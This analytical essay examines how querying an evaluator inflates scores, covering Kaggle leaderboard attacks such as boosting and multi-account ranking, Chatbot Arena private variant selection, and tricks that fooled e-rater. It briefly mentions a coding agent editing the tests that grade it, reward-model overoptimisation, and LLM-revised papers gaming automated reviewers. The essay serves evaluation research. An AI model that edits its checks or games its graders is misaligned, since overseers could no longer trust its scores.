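# What happens to evaluation when the evaluated party can query the evaluator

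## What a score means when the evaluated party can test against the evaluator

Before handing in an essay, a student can now paste the draft and the assignment's rubric into AI Grader, a tool from the writing-software company Grammarly, and get a predicted grade with a list of suggestions. If she edits a paragraph and tries again, the prediction may change. According to Grammarly's *Predict your grade with AI Grader*, free users get one prediction a day and paying users get as many as they like. According to University at Buffalo's *Grammarly's new AI tools*, a briefing for teaching staff, she can also enter her instructor's name and university, and the program will look the instructor up.

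Grammarly's *AI Grader user guide* warns students that AI Grader only estimates the grade their teacher will give. In other classrooms, students practise on the same program that scores them. *How the Criterion Service Works*, from the large American testing organisation ETS, describes a program that scores each essay immediately and lets students revise and resubmit. Suppose our student uses such a program, with no limit on resubmissions, and can hand in whichever version she prefers. What can her teacher still learn from her final score?

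Lenders, search engines, bank regulators and AI developers face the same question, and the same terms apply to all of them. An evaluator is any person, program or model that turns a submission into a score, rank or verdict. A query is one use of the evaluator by the evaluated party to learn how a submission would fare. Target quality is what the evaluator is meant to measure (here, how well the student writes and argues), and the score is only evidence about it. Gaming means raising the score without raising target quality, even unintentionally. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), a study of automated peer review, uses the word only for edits made solely to get a better automated review.

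### Levels of access

How much the student can learn depends on what she can see or touch. Access comes in roughly five levels:

- Knowing the criteria: a student reads the exam board's rubric before she writes.
- Seeing a score: an entrant in a machine-learning contest uploads predictions and gets back one number.
- Seeing a score with reasons: Criterion returns an overall score plus comments on grammar, usage, mechanics, style and organisation.
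- Holding a copy of the evaluator: an author runs a paper through the same downloadable model, with the same prompt, that the reviewer will use.
- Being able to alter the evaluator: a coding agent can edit the tests that grade its code.

Knowing the criteria can help an evaluated party a lot, even without any queries. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), a language model instructed to optimise for each dimension of the rubric earned grades comparable to or higher than those of students, who could in principle do the same from the same public criteria. A query that returns only a score gives a student feedback, but she has to guess which of her changes affected it. If the evaluator also gives reasons, she has less guessing to do. If she has her own copy of the evaluator, nobody can limit her queries or even count them.

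Altering the evaluator is different because the submission no longer matters. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) give the example of a teacher who changes the grades. Nobody has learned anything more, and the grades stop measuring learning.

The number of queries is a separate matter from the level. Ten thousand bare scores may well reveal more than three scores with reasons.

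### Three things a query can do

Querying the evaluator can lead to real improvement. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), the small model Haiku 4.5 scored 45 per cent with a grader's feedback and 8 per cent without it, because the grader pointed out that its data were made up, a breach of the rules that the model had not noticed. Four stronger models, given the same extra resources but no feedback, came within three percentage points of their scores with feedback. Feedback therefore raised both score and quality when the model lacked information about the task, and otherwise made very little difference.

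The evaluated party can also use queries to select a result that a noisy evaluator scored highly by chance, or to find a systematic error in the evaluator, such as a feature that raises the score without improving quality. Only these two effects make the score diverge from quality.

A rising score alone does not show which of the three is at work. Hatzel and colleagues had a language model revise papers over ten rounds in response to automated reviews, and in specific scenarios the overall score rose for 36 per cent of 984 papers. To investigate the cause, they varied the edits they allowed. One condition permitted only cosmetic changes, which kept the science fixed, while another permitted fabricated results. Even the cosmetic condition leaves some doubt about the cause, since a clearer paper is arguably a better one.

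### Ten equally good drafts

Luck alone can raise the score. Suppose the student writes ten equally good drafts, each deserving a 3.0 (a B) on the American four-point scale. The program scores each draft at its true grade plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 grade points. Any one draft's score is therefore correct on average. But the student runs all ten and keeps the highest score. The expected maximum of ten independent standard normal draws is about 1.54, so the highest score exceeds the true grade by an average of about 0.77 (1.54 × 0.5). Her B essay gets about 3.77 on average, slightly above an A-minus.

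The gain grows slowly with the number of drafts. Two drafts give an expected excess of 0.28, twenty give 0.93 and a hundred give 1.25.

Half a grade point is too large to come from the run-to-run noise of recent automated graders. In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), one model graded the same 435 exams four times, and the standard deviation of an exam's four totals averaged 0.52 points out of 40. Nearly half the exams got the same total every time. *iRULER* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 640 essays, with five runs each, and reports a spread of 1.69 points out of 100. With that much noise, taking the best of ten tries would raise a score by 2 or 3 per cent of the scale.

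The example fits a human marker better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports that two trained raters scoring one set of English-language school essays over a five-point range differed by 0.63 points (root mean square). If their errors are independent and equal in size, each rater's error is about 0.45 points.

Whether the student keeps her 0.77 advantage depends on how the final grade is set. If her highest recorded score counts, she keeps all of it. If the program grades the chosen draft again and the error was pure run-to-run noise, the new score is an ordinary draw, so the advantage disappears on average. But some errors recur whenever the same draft is graded. A program that always gives the same text the same score can still overrate one phrasing relative to an equally good one, and a student who has found that phrasing will get the same inflated score again.

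Real drafts also differ in quality, so picking the top score selects partly for quality and partly for luck. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived the proportions for reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences.

### Errors that do not average out

Suppose the program overrates length. Gao and colleagues describe how this can happen. Longer answers are generally better in the examples a grader learns from, so the grader comes to reward length without limit, even where more words no longer help. The student adds a page of padding to one draft, and her grade rises by half a point. She pads another draft, and the grade rises by the same amount.

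Her teacher could run the program ten times on each essay and average the results. That would cut the standard deviation of the random error from 0.5 to about 0.16, but it wouldn't change the half point for padding.

In Sunkavalli's audit, the lasting errors were larger than the noise. Twelve language models each graded 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Run-to-run noise made up 7.8 per cent of the variance in scores (a standard deviation of about 43 points). Differences in overall harshness between the models made up 16.7 per cent (about 64 points). Another 14.3 per cent (about 59 points) came from particular models consistently rating particular essays higher or lower than the other models did.

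Grading an essay repeatedly reduces only the noise in its score. A student can't do much about a program's harshness by rewriting, because it affects every draft equally, although she could look for a more lenient program. With many queries, she could also search for the program's quirks about particular essays. These quirks are hard to remove. After Sunkavalli corrected each model against 100 human-graded essays, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160, and a more flexible correction reduced it to 154. These figures only suggest how much room there is for gaming, since nobody in the audit was trying to exploit the quirks, and the quirks may vary less between drafts of one essay than between essays by different people.

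Systematic error is also worse than noise because other people can reuse it. A lucky score helps only one draft, but a student who finds that the grader rewards padding can pad the next assignment too. Any number of classmates can then do the same without querying the grader themselves.

Testing against the evaluator can also make the work worse. Submitting whichever of ten equally good drafts happens to score highest doesn't harm the essay, but padding it to raise the score makes it worse to read. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) make a related distinction between cases where pushing a measure further is useless for the true goal and cases where it is harmful. They prove that the result depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur, which is described by the tail of the gap's distribution. Harm is more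 likely when that tail is long.

### Goodhart's law

The law in that title comes from Charles Goodhart, a longtime Bank of England economist, who stated it in 1975 about monetary policy. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) quotes the original wording, that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version most people know is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this version and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

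*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains the law with wedding rings. Ring sales in April predict weddings in June and, more loosely, births a year or so later. But a government could not slow population growth by restricting ring sales, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying. Similarly, essay length may well go with quality as long as nobody is writing for the program, because students with more to say write more. Once length earns the grade, even students with nothing to say have a reason to write long essays, and they do.

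This is why a good validation result may not carry over. Researchers validate a grading program by measuring how well its grades agree with human grades on a set of essays. *iRULER*, for instance, reports agreement of 0.68 between GPT-4.1 and expert raters, on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The essays came from an existing collection, so the figure describes writing by people who were not revising against GPT-4.1's scores. When students can query the program, the essays it receives change. If a program grades 99 kinds of essay correctly and overrates the hundredth by a full grade, and all kinds are equally common, validation shows an average error of one hundredth of a grade. But if a student with enough queries finds the hundredth kind, and she and her friends all submit it, the average error on their essays is a full grade, even though the program has not changed.

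Hennessy and Goodhart model this. A statistician fits a prediction formula to data from people who had no reason to adjust their figures, then publishes the formula. The next group can inflate their figures, and inflating a feature by *a* costs *ca*²/2. If the formula gives that feature weight β, each person gains β*a*, so the best choice is *a* = β/*c*, and the prediction ends up too high by β²/*c*. The features with the largest weights therefore attract the most manipulation.

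If manipulation is equally hard for everyone in this model, it raises every score by the same amount. The statistician can correct the scores by subtracting a constant, and the ranking doesn't change, though everyone has wasted some effort. This correction fails when some people manipulate more than others. Gamba and Hennessy (2024), in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, show one way this happens in lending. A better-looking figure lowers the interest rate most for borrowers who start with a poor score, so in the standard statistical models the weakest borrowers manipulate most. A lender who keeps the old formula then overstates their credit scores more than anyone else's.

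None of this makes collapse inevitable, and Goodhart wrote only that a statistical regularity will "tend to" collapse. If the easiest way to get a higher score is to write a better essay, access to the evaluator does no harm.

### A judge the student could not query

The teacher can learn a lot by giving the final draft to a held-out judge, a colleague whose opinion the student had no chance to test. Gao and colleagues used the same check in an experiment. They selected outputs from a language model, and also trained the model, to score well on one reward model. They then measured the results with a second, "gold" model that had played no part in the optimisation. The gold score rose at first but later fell while the first model's score was still rising.

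Running the same program again and asking a held-out judge reveal different things:

| Source of the higher score | Same program, fresh run | Held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Gain remains | Gain remains |
| Run-to-run luck | Gain disappears on average | Gain disappears on average |
| Systematic error in the program | Gain remains | Gain disappears, unless the judge shares the error |

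A colleague who also overrates long essays will confirm the inflated grade, so agreement between two evaluators is reassuring only to the extent that their errors differ. The student also must not learn the colleague's grade for each draft before writing the next. If she does, her later drafts are adaptive submissions, chosen in light of earlier scores, and the colleague's grades become a less reliable check. Researchers have bounded how quickly this happens in machine-learning competitions.

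## Machine learning competitions and public leaderboards

Kaggle, a website launched in 2010 and bought by Google in 2017, hosts prediction contests. A company or research group supplies the data and often prize money. Entrants receive a training set of examples with the right answers, called labels, and a test set without labels. They build a model from the training set, use it to predict the test set's labels and upload the predictions. Kaggle scores each upload and ranks the entrants on a public leaderboard.

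Entrants can upload many times while a contest runs, so Kaggle divides the hidden labels into a public part and a private part. The server scores every upload on both. It shows the public score immediately but withholds the private score, which decides the winners, until the contest ends. Entrants must predict every row of the test set without knowing which rows are public.

Every contest has a public leaderboard that entrants can query and a held-out set that they can't. The gap between an entry's scores on the two is an estimate of how much the queries have inflated its public score. Few other evaluators have a built-in check like this.

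### Why the usual error bound fails

Suppose the public part of the test set holds *n* = 4,000 yes-or-no labels. An entry's score on them will differ somewhat from its accuracy on new data, because some entries happen to suit those particular examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the probability that this error exceeds ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²*n*) for one entry. For *k* entries, adding up the *k* probabilities shows that the chance of at least one such error is at most 2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*).

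With 95 per cent confidence, this puts a single entry's score within 2.1 percentage points of its true accuracy. For 400 entries, all the scores are within 3.5 points, and for a million they are all within 4.7, so extra queries seem to add little error.

But the calculation assumes that the entrant chose all her entries without information about the public labels. Once she uses a score to choose her next entry, the assumption fails. Statisticians and computer scientists call the study of this problem adaptive data analysis.

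### Four hundred random guesses

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no model and no training data. They call it the boosting attack, and it has four steps:

1. Fill in the whole test set at random, *k* times, and submit each version.
2. Read off the *k* public scores.
3. Keep the versions that scored 50 per cent or better, which is at least as good as chance.
4. For each row, take the majority vote of the kept versions, and submit the result.

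Suppose a competitor submits 400 random versions to a leaderboard with 4,000 public labels. Each version gets half the labels right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.79 percentage points. About 200 versions will score 50 per cent or better, and those will average about 50.63 per cent. A majority vote among these 200 combines their small edges. On any one public label, about 101.3 of the 200 votes are right on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so by the normal approximation the majority is right on about 57 per cent of the public labels.

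The majority vote is right half the time on the private labels, because the public scores contain no information about them. So none of the seven-point gain carries over to the private labels. The gain is twice the 3.5 points that the usual bound allows for 400 entries. The entrant doesn't need to know which rows are public, since her votes on the private rows are harmless noise.

Picking the luckiest of her 400 versions, as the student did with her ten drafts, would have gained her only about 2.3 points. The attack does better because it combines small lucky gains from many versions.

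The bound can be repaired, but the repaired version isn't much use. The final entry depends on 400 decisions to keep or discard a version, so it could have been any of 2⁴⁰⁰ majority votes, and a valid bound has to cover all of them. Replacing *k* with 2⁴⁰⁰ in the formula gives a margin of about 19 points.

Blum and Hardt show that the fictitious gain grows at least in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). In the example it is roughly 0.225 × √(*k*/*n*), so 1,600 queries would gain about 14 points. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, gains more per query by reversing every answer in the versions that scored below 50 per cent instead of discarding them. On a simulated leaderboard with 1,000 labels, this raised a score from 50 per cent to 80 per cent within 1,000 submissions.

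### Fewer queries and rounder scores

When Blum and Hardt wrote, Kaggle protected its public leaderboard mainly by limiting how often entrants could submit. The gain from querying grows with the square root of the number of queries, so cutting them from 400 to 100 only halves it, to about 3.6 points. The gain is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of public labels, so organisers would need 100,000 labels instead of 4,000 to cut the gain from 400 queries to 1.4 points.

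Kaggle also rounded its scores, typically to five decimal places, but this gives no protection against this attack. Blum and Hardt's proof still holds if the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√*n*, which is about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

Even hiding the scores may not be enough. Zheng considers a leaderboard that shows only exact ranks, based on each account's best entry so far. An entrant with two accounts submits a guess from the first, changes one label and submits the result from the second. Whichever account ranks higher has the right answer for that label. She then changes another label in the better version, submits it from the other account and watches whether that account moves ahead. By repeating this, she can eventually get every public label right.

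*Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) points out that capping submissions and rounding scores also make it harder for honest entrants to refine their models, which is what contest organisers want them to do.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy limits what an entrant learns from each query. Their algorithm, the Ladder, keeps showing a team's previous best score until a new entry beats it by some margin, then publishes the new score rounded to a multiple of that margin. Suppose the margin is one point and a team's best score is 80 per cent. An entry that scores 80.6 changes nothing, while one that scores 81.3 moves the team up to 81.

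This helps because accuracy can't go above 100 per cent, so a one-point margin allows only about a hundred improvements, however many entries the team submits. The team learns only which entries brought an improvement and what the new score was. About (1/η + 2) × log₂(4*k*/η) bits are enough to record this history, where η is the margin and *k* is the number of submissions. With a five-point margin, that is about 330 bits for 400 submissions and about 580 for a million. An ordinary leaderboard gives the boosting attack one useful bit per submission, or a million bits for a million submissions.

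Fewer possible histories mean fewer possible next entries, so the usual bound can cover them all. Blum and Hardt measure the leaderboard's error as the largest gap, at any point in the contest, between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the entrant's best entry so far. With a well-chosen margin, this error is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), whatever strategy the entrant follows.

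This bound has the advantage of barely depending on *k*. With 4,000 labels and 400 submissions, it is about 0.15 (leaving out an unspecified constant), and a million submissions raise it only to about 0.18. But an error of 15 points is too large for a contest of that size, and because of the cube root, reducing it takes many more labels. Zheng estimates, ignoring logarithmic factors, that organisers need about 1,000 labels for an error of ten points and about a million for an error of one point. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than order √(log(*k*)/*n*), even if the entrant fixes all her entries in advance.

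In practice, the Ladder did better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own margin by checking whether each new entry is significantly better than the previous best. They ran a boosting attack adapted to this version on 4,000 simulated labels. The inflation was no more than one would expect from the highest-scoring of *k* random entries.

They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality, in which 200 teams took part. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. In the top ten of the private ranking, only the sixth and eighth places changed, and in the public ranking only the fifth, sixth and seventh. None of these differences was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary contest. It can't tell us much about whether the Ladder helps, since the entrants had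 hardly overfitted in the first place. (To overfit, here, is to adapt to the quirks of the public labels.)

### Ways around the Ladder

The Ladder keeps a separate record for each account, so an entrant can get around it by opening more accounts. Zheng extends the bound to an entrant with *M* accounts and finds that it grows as the cube root of *M* log(*k*)/*n*. If an entrant submits every entry from a new account, the Ladder offers no protection, because it shows the score of each account's first entry. Blum and Hardt suggest a variant that keeps one record per rank instead of one per team and doesn't depend on knowing who is behind an account.

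The Ladder is also weak when samples are small. Chaibub Neto and colleagues attacked it in contests where entrants predict a number. The attacker submits a simple model for each available feature, one at a time. She keeps the feature that produced the last improvement in the displayed score, since it happened to fit the public data. She then tries adding each of the other features to it, and repeats the process.

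One simulation used 1,000 features and 120 samples, about a third of them on the public leaderboard. The answers were shuffled so that no feature could predict them. After ten rounds of the attack, the model's error on the leaderboard was around 0.4, on a scale where always guessing the average gives about 1. Its expected error on the final test was still close to 1. The attack takes nearly 10,000 submissions, so even a generous cap on submissions would stop it. But the result matters for medical contests, where the data may come from a clinical trial that nobody can repeat on a larger scale.

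Chaibub Neto and colleagues proposed replacing the exact score with an average over random resamples of the leaderboard data, which makes it slightly noisy. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, also adds noise and proves that this reduces the worst-case error to order *n*^(−0.4), up to logarithmic factors. The same paper describes another way to beat the original Ladder. An entrant who already knows the answers to some easy examples can release them gradually, so that each new batch of random guesses still counts as an improvement and she keeps getting feedback.

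In Hardt's simulations, the majority-vote attack mostly failed once the noise was about three times the chance variation in a random entry's score. With 4,000 labels, that is about 2.4 percentage points. The best entries in a Kaggle contest often lie within a few points of each other, so this much noise would scramble their order on the public leaderboard.

The idea of protecting a test set with noise comes from earlier work on adaptive data analysis, including *The reusable holdout*, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in 2015. They borrowed the idea from differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Analysts query the test data only through an algorithm whose answers depend very little on any single example. This keeps them from adapting very closely to the sample as a whole, so they can safely reuse the data many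 times.

Under a standard assumption about which problems are hard for computers, no efficient method can give accurate answers to many more than *n*² adaptive queries. The Ladder avoids this limit only because it isn't designed to give an accurate score for every entry.

### What Kaggle entrants actually did

All of these results concern the worst case. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined ordinary contests, comparing the public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It found little sign of substantial overfitting.

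The most popular of the contests scored by accuracy (the share of correct predictions) drew 35,247 submissions and had 249,344 public labels. A single entrant who had used that many queries for a boosting attack on yes-or-no labels would have gained about 8 points. But public and private accuracy were nearly identical, even among the top 10 per cent of entries, which had presumably adapted most to the public labels. In two of the other three most popular contests scored by accuracy, the top entries' public and private scores differed, but only by about a point, and in one of those two the private scores were higher.

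Of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, five had large average gaps, which Roelofs and colleagues attribute to other problems. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. Another had only 90 public examples, and a third had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. Setting all of these aside is a little generous, since the theory predicts trouble when test sets are tiny, and Roelofs and colleagues themselves note that such sets are easier to overfit. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

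The most sensitive of their tests did find more large gaps than one would expect from a random split alone, in most of the four most popular accuracy contests. Large gaps were most common among the top entries and least common among teams' first submissions, as one would expect if entrants were adapting slightly to the public labels. However, many entries resemble each other, so a single unlucky split can produce many large gaps. The gaps were small in any case.

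Bönisch and Losaria (2025) reviewed fifteen years of Kaggle in *Kaggle Chronicles* and concluded that its users' models generalise well on average.

### Why honest entrants leak less

Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for the large gap between theory and practice. If people use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, and ignore smaller differences, they are effectively running the Ladder on themselves, even though the scores contain much more information.

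Honest entries are also much more alike than random guesses. The boosting attack needs hundreds of unrelated entries so that their small advantages add up. Real entrants tend to use the same software libraries and make the same mistakes. Among the top 50 entries in the photo contest, scores moved up and down together when Blum and Hardt re-split the data. If two models disagree on only a few examples, luck can't separate their scores by much, so a hundred such models offer far fewer chances of a lucky score than a hundred independent guesses.

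Roelofs and colleagues conclude that in these contests it was easier to build a better model than to overfit substantially. An entrant with a training set full of useful patterns will usually gain more from studying it than from extracting information from the leaderboard.

Entrants also have little incentive to overfit to the public leaderboard, because the private score decides who wins and a false lead brings at most a few weeks of recognition. Kaggle also limited how often they could submit. Roelofs and colleagues doubt that restricting the reuse of test sets makes machine learning more reliable, but their data don't cover competitions with unlimited queries and a prize for the public score. Software agents that automatically tune their work on a scoring service may also behave differently from these entrants.

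### Chatbot Arena

On some leaderboards, the reward is the public score itself. Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023 and is now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 per cent of the votes between them, excluding ties.

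On a leaderboard that ranks models by user votes, new prompts and votes arrive every day, so there is no fixed list of labels to extract. But developers can still enter several versions of a model under anonymous names, look at the scores and release only the one that scores highest.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers were doing this on a large scale. They collected a sample of Arena's battles between January and March 2025 and counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Counting Arena's separate leaderboard for vision models brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private tests by academic labs. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard and had complained to Arena about how rarely visitors saw them.)

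To estimate how much private testing helped, Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who draws each variant's score from a range of possible scores and keeps the highest. Their paper's summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but its revised text reports only about 50 points from 20 variants.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the original simulation had nothing to do with Arena. The simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and that width determines the result. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

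LMArena is right that the gain depends almost entirely on how widely the variants' scores are spread. The calculation used for the student's ten drafts gives a standard deviation of about 65 points if ten variants produce a gain of 100 points, about 27 if 20 variants produce a gain of 50, and about 5 for LMArena's figure.

The lowest figure is close to what voting noise alone would produce. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 equally good variants would score about 14 points too high. The higher figures make sense only if the scores are based on far fewer votes or the variants differ in quality.

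### Two experiments with real variants

Singh and colleagues also tested real models on Arena. First, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators that they were the same. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena replies that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since each score has a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But it doesn't really answer the complaint that a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from the noise. With margins of this size, choosing the higher score from two identical copies adds about 6 points on average.

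In their second experiment, Singh and colleagues compared two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. The variants scored 1097 and 1059 on Arena, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably at least partly real. A developer who can't tell from internal tests which variant Arena's visitors will prefer can find out by submitting both.

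LMArena argues that this isn't a distortion, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and any gain from luck disappears as visitors cast new votes. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a rival who enters only one variant doesn't get this help. In another of their simulations, a weaker family of models outranked a stronger one because the weaker family's developer could choose among several variants. LMArena says that every developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it published its rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024.

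Both sides are partly right about luck. If the private votes stay in the average, the lucky part of the score shrinks as new votes come in, and a third of it remains once the model has twice as many new votes as private ones. If the operators discard the private votes, the lucky part disappears immediately.

Fresh votes don't help if Arena's visitors consistently prefer something other than quality, such as a pleasing style, because a variant that wins for that reason will keep winning. This was the worry about Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was a version Meta had customised "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the version Meta had released to the public.

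Private tests also let developers see what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles Arena, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model instead of human voters. The objection is fair if the figure is treated as a gain on Arena itself, but it doesn't settle how much a developer could gain there by training on the same kind of data.

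Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, considers leaderboards judged by language models. Developers have more room for lucky scores on such a leaderboard if it relies on a single judge and a single wording of the instructions. Using Arena's data, Messing estimates that a design that averages over such choices would reduce the possible range of gaming by about 43 per cent.

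### Arena's rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every private variant, with no option to withdraw it, and to cap the number of variants, for example at three per developer at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. As of April 30, 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* allows developers to test multiple variants before release, subject only to the system's constraints. Arena shares the results with the developer privately, and the developer can withdraw a variant before the test ends. Once the test of a public model begins, however, Arena won't stop it and will publish the score.

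On September 18, 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for models that developers had first tested privately and anonymously, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The tag stays until enough people have voted on the public version. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena had planned to ask for 2,000 new votes, and only where a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena now applies the tag to every model tested in this way, but its current rules don't include the number of votes required.

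Arena has also responded to the problem of leaderboard models that differ from the released versions. A developer who wants a score on the leaderboard before a model's full release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of Arena's policy that also covers its newer agent mode, keeps all of these rules. It doesn't require developers to disclose how many variants they tried, so visitors can't tell how many candidates a new top-ranked model was chosen from.

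## Students and automated graders

Students are seldom graded on a held-out set, unlike Kaggle entrants, who compete for a private score that nobody sees until the contest ends. The program that scores students' practice work may also give the real grade, and a trick that works on one assignment will probably work on the next.

### How a program scores an essay

No program can count "aptness of word choice", so Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-scoring program in the 1960s, proposed counting something related, such as the proportion of words that aren't on a list of common ones. Page called the quality the "trin" and the countable stand-in the "prox". Les Perelman, a persistent critic of machine scoring who directed writing programmes at MIT, argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) that automated essay scoring has not really progressed beyond this idea.

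Criterion uses e-rater, ETS's scoring program. It measures eleven features, according to *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014). Nine concern the quality of the writing, including grammar, style, organisation and vocabulary complexity. The other two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same topic. Some of these measures are cruder than their names suggest. Perelman explains that e-rater judges vocabulary by the rarity and length of the words, and organisation and development by the number of paragraphs and their average length.

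To combine the features, ETS collects essays that human readers have already scored and uses regression to find the weights that best reproduce those scores. The result is a formula of the form

score = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₁₁*x*₁₁,

where each *x* is a feature and each *b* its weight. Suppose, to simplify, that length is one of the features and that the formula adds 0.3 points on a six-point scale for every extra 100 words. A candidate who has written 300 words can then paste the same 300 words in again and gain 0.9 points.

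Such formulas match human scores well on ordinary essays. ETS researchers compared scores on 113 opinion-essay topics from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American admissions test for postgraduate study. Two human readers' scores correlated at 0.74, while e-rater's scores correlated at about 0.8 with the first reader's. The two topic-specific features hardly improved the match, which the researchers took as a sign that human readers don't give much weight to content either. That seems too strong, because the two features only register which words an essay contains, and vocabulary may not vary enough to matter among candidates who are all trying to answer the question.

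### Writers who knew the formula

In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues invited people to fool e-rater, the essay-scoring program that ETS began using on the GRE in 2008. Twenty-seven people took part, including students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. For each topic, they had to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and one it would score too low. ETS explained how the program worked, including the cue words it looked for. The procedure included no trial scores, so the writers knew the criteria but couldn't query the evaluator.

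Two trained readers and e-rater then scored the 63 essays. Wendler and Bridgeman report that 26 of the 30 essays aiming for an undeservedly high score got one. The excess was at least one point in 20 cases and at least three points in three. Lowering the score was harder, and 10 of 24 attempts succeeded.

The tricks that produced the largest gaps relied on repetition. One repeated the same set of paragraphs several times. Another repeated a single paragraph with a reworded first sentence, a few substituted words and the remaining sentences in a different order. Rambling essays with faulty logic could also do well if they used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

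Some of these successes are less impressive than they look. At the time, e-rater seldom gave very high or very low scores, so an essay bad enough to get a 1 from the readers would probably have got a higher score from e-rater without any trick. But this can't explain the extreme cases. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement from NCTE, the main American association of English teachers, notes that some of the essays got a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from the readers.

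A comparison with ordinary essays provides better evidence. In a companion study, about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote GRE essays, and e-rater's scores were within a point of the human scores 93 per cent of the time. For the essays written to fool it, that fell to about 65 per cent. Human readers also agreed with each other less often on those essays, but only slightly (92 per cent, down from 99). Knowing the criteria was enough for the writers to cause most of this drop, even though they never queried e-rater.

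ETS responded with filters for repeated words and off-topic essays. According to a later summary by Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), also titled *Stumping e-rater*, newer versions of e-rater flag repetitive essays and send them to human raters without scoring them.

### The BABEL generator

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL. A user enters up to three keywords, and the program returns a meaningless essay of about 500 words. One of its essays contains the sentence "The reprimand should, in any case, be rapacious, abhorrent, and enthusiastic." E-rater gave that essay a 6, the highest possible score.

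BABEL's creators had more access than the writers in the ETS study. They based the design on a published description of e-rater's features, and they could also get scores by paying for practice GRE essays on Score It Now, an ETS website. Perelman reports scores for 38 essays, half of them opinion essays and half analyses of an argument. The scores ranged from 4 to 6, and 16 essays got a 6. However, *BABEL Generator* mentions another response that got a zero for being off topic.

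Length seems to have helped a great deal. E-rater accepted up to 1,000 words, so Perelman produced longer essays by interleaving the paragraphs of two BABEL essays on the same keywords. Fourteen of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words. To match that length, a real GRE candidate, who has 30 minutes per essay, would have to type about 32 words a minute without stopping to think. Rare words on their own may add little to a score. In a study ETS researchers published the same year, replacing 5 per cent of an essay's words with longer and rarer ones raised its score only modestly.

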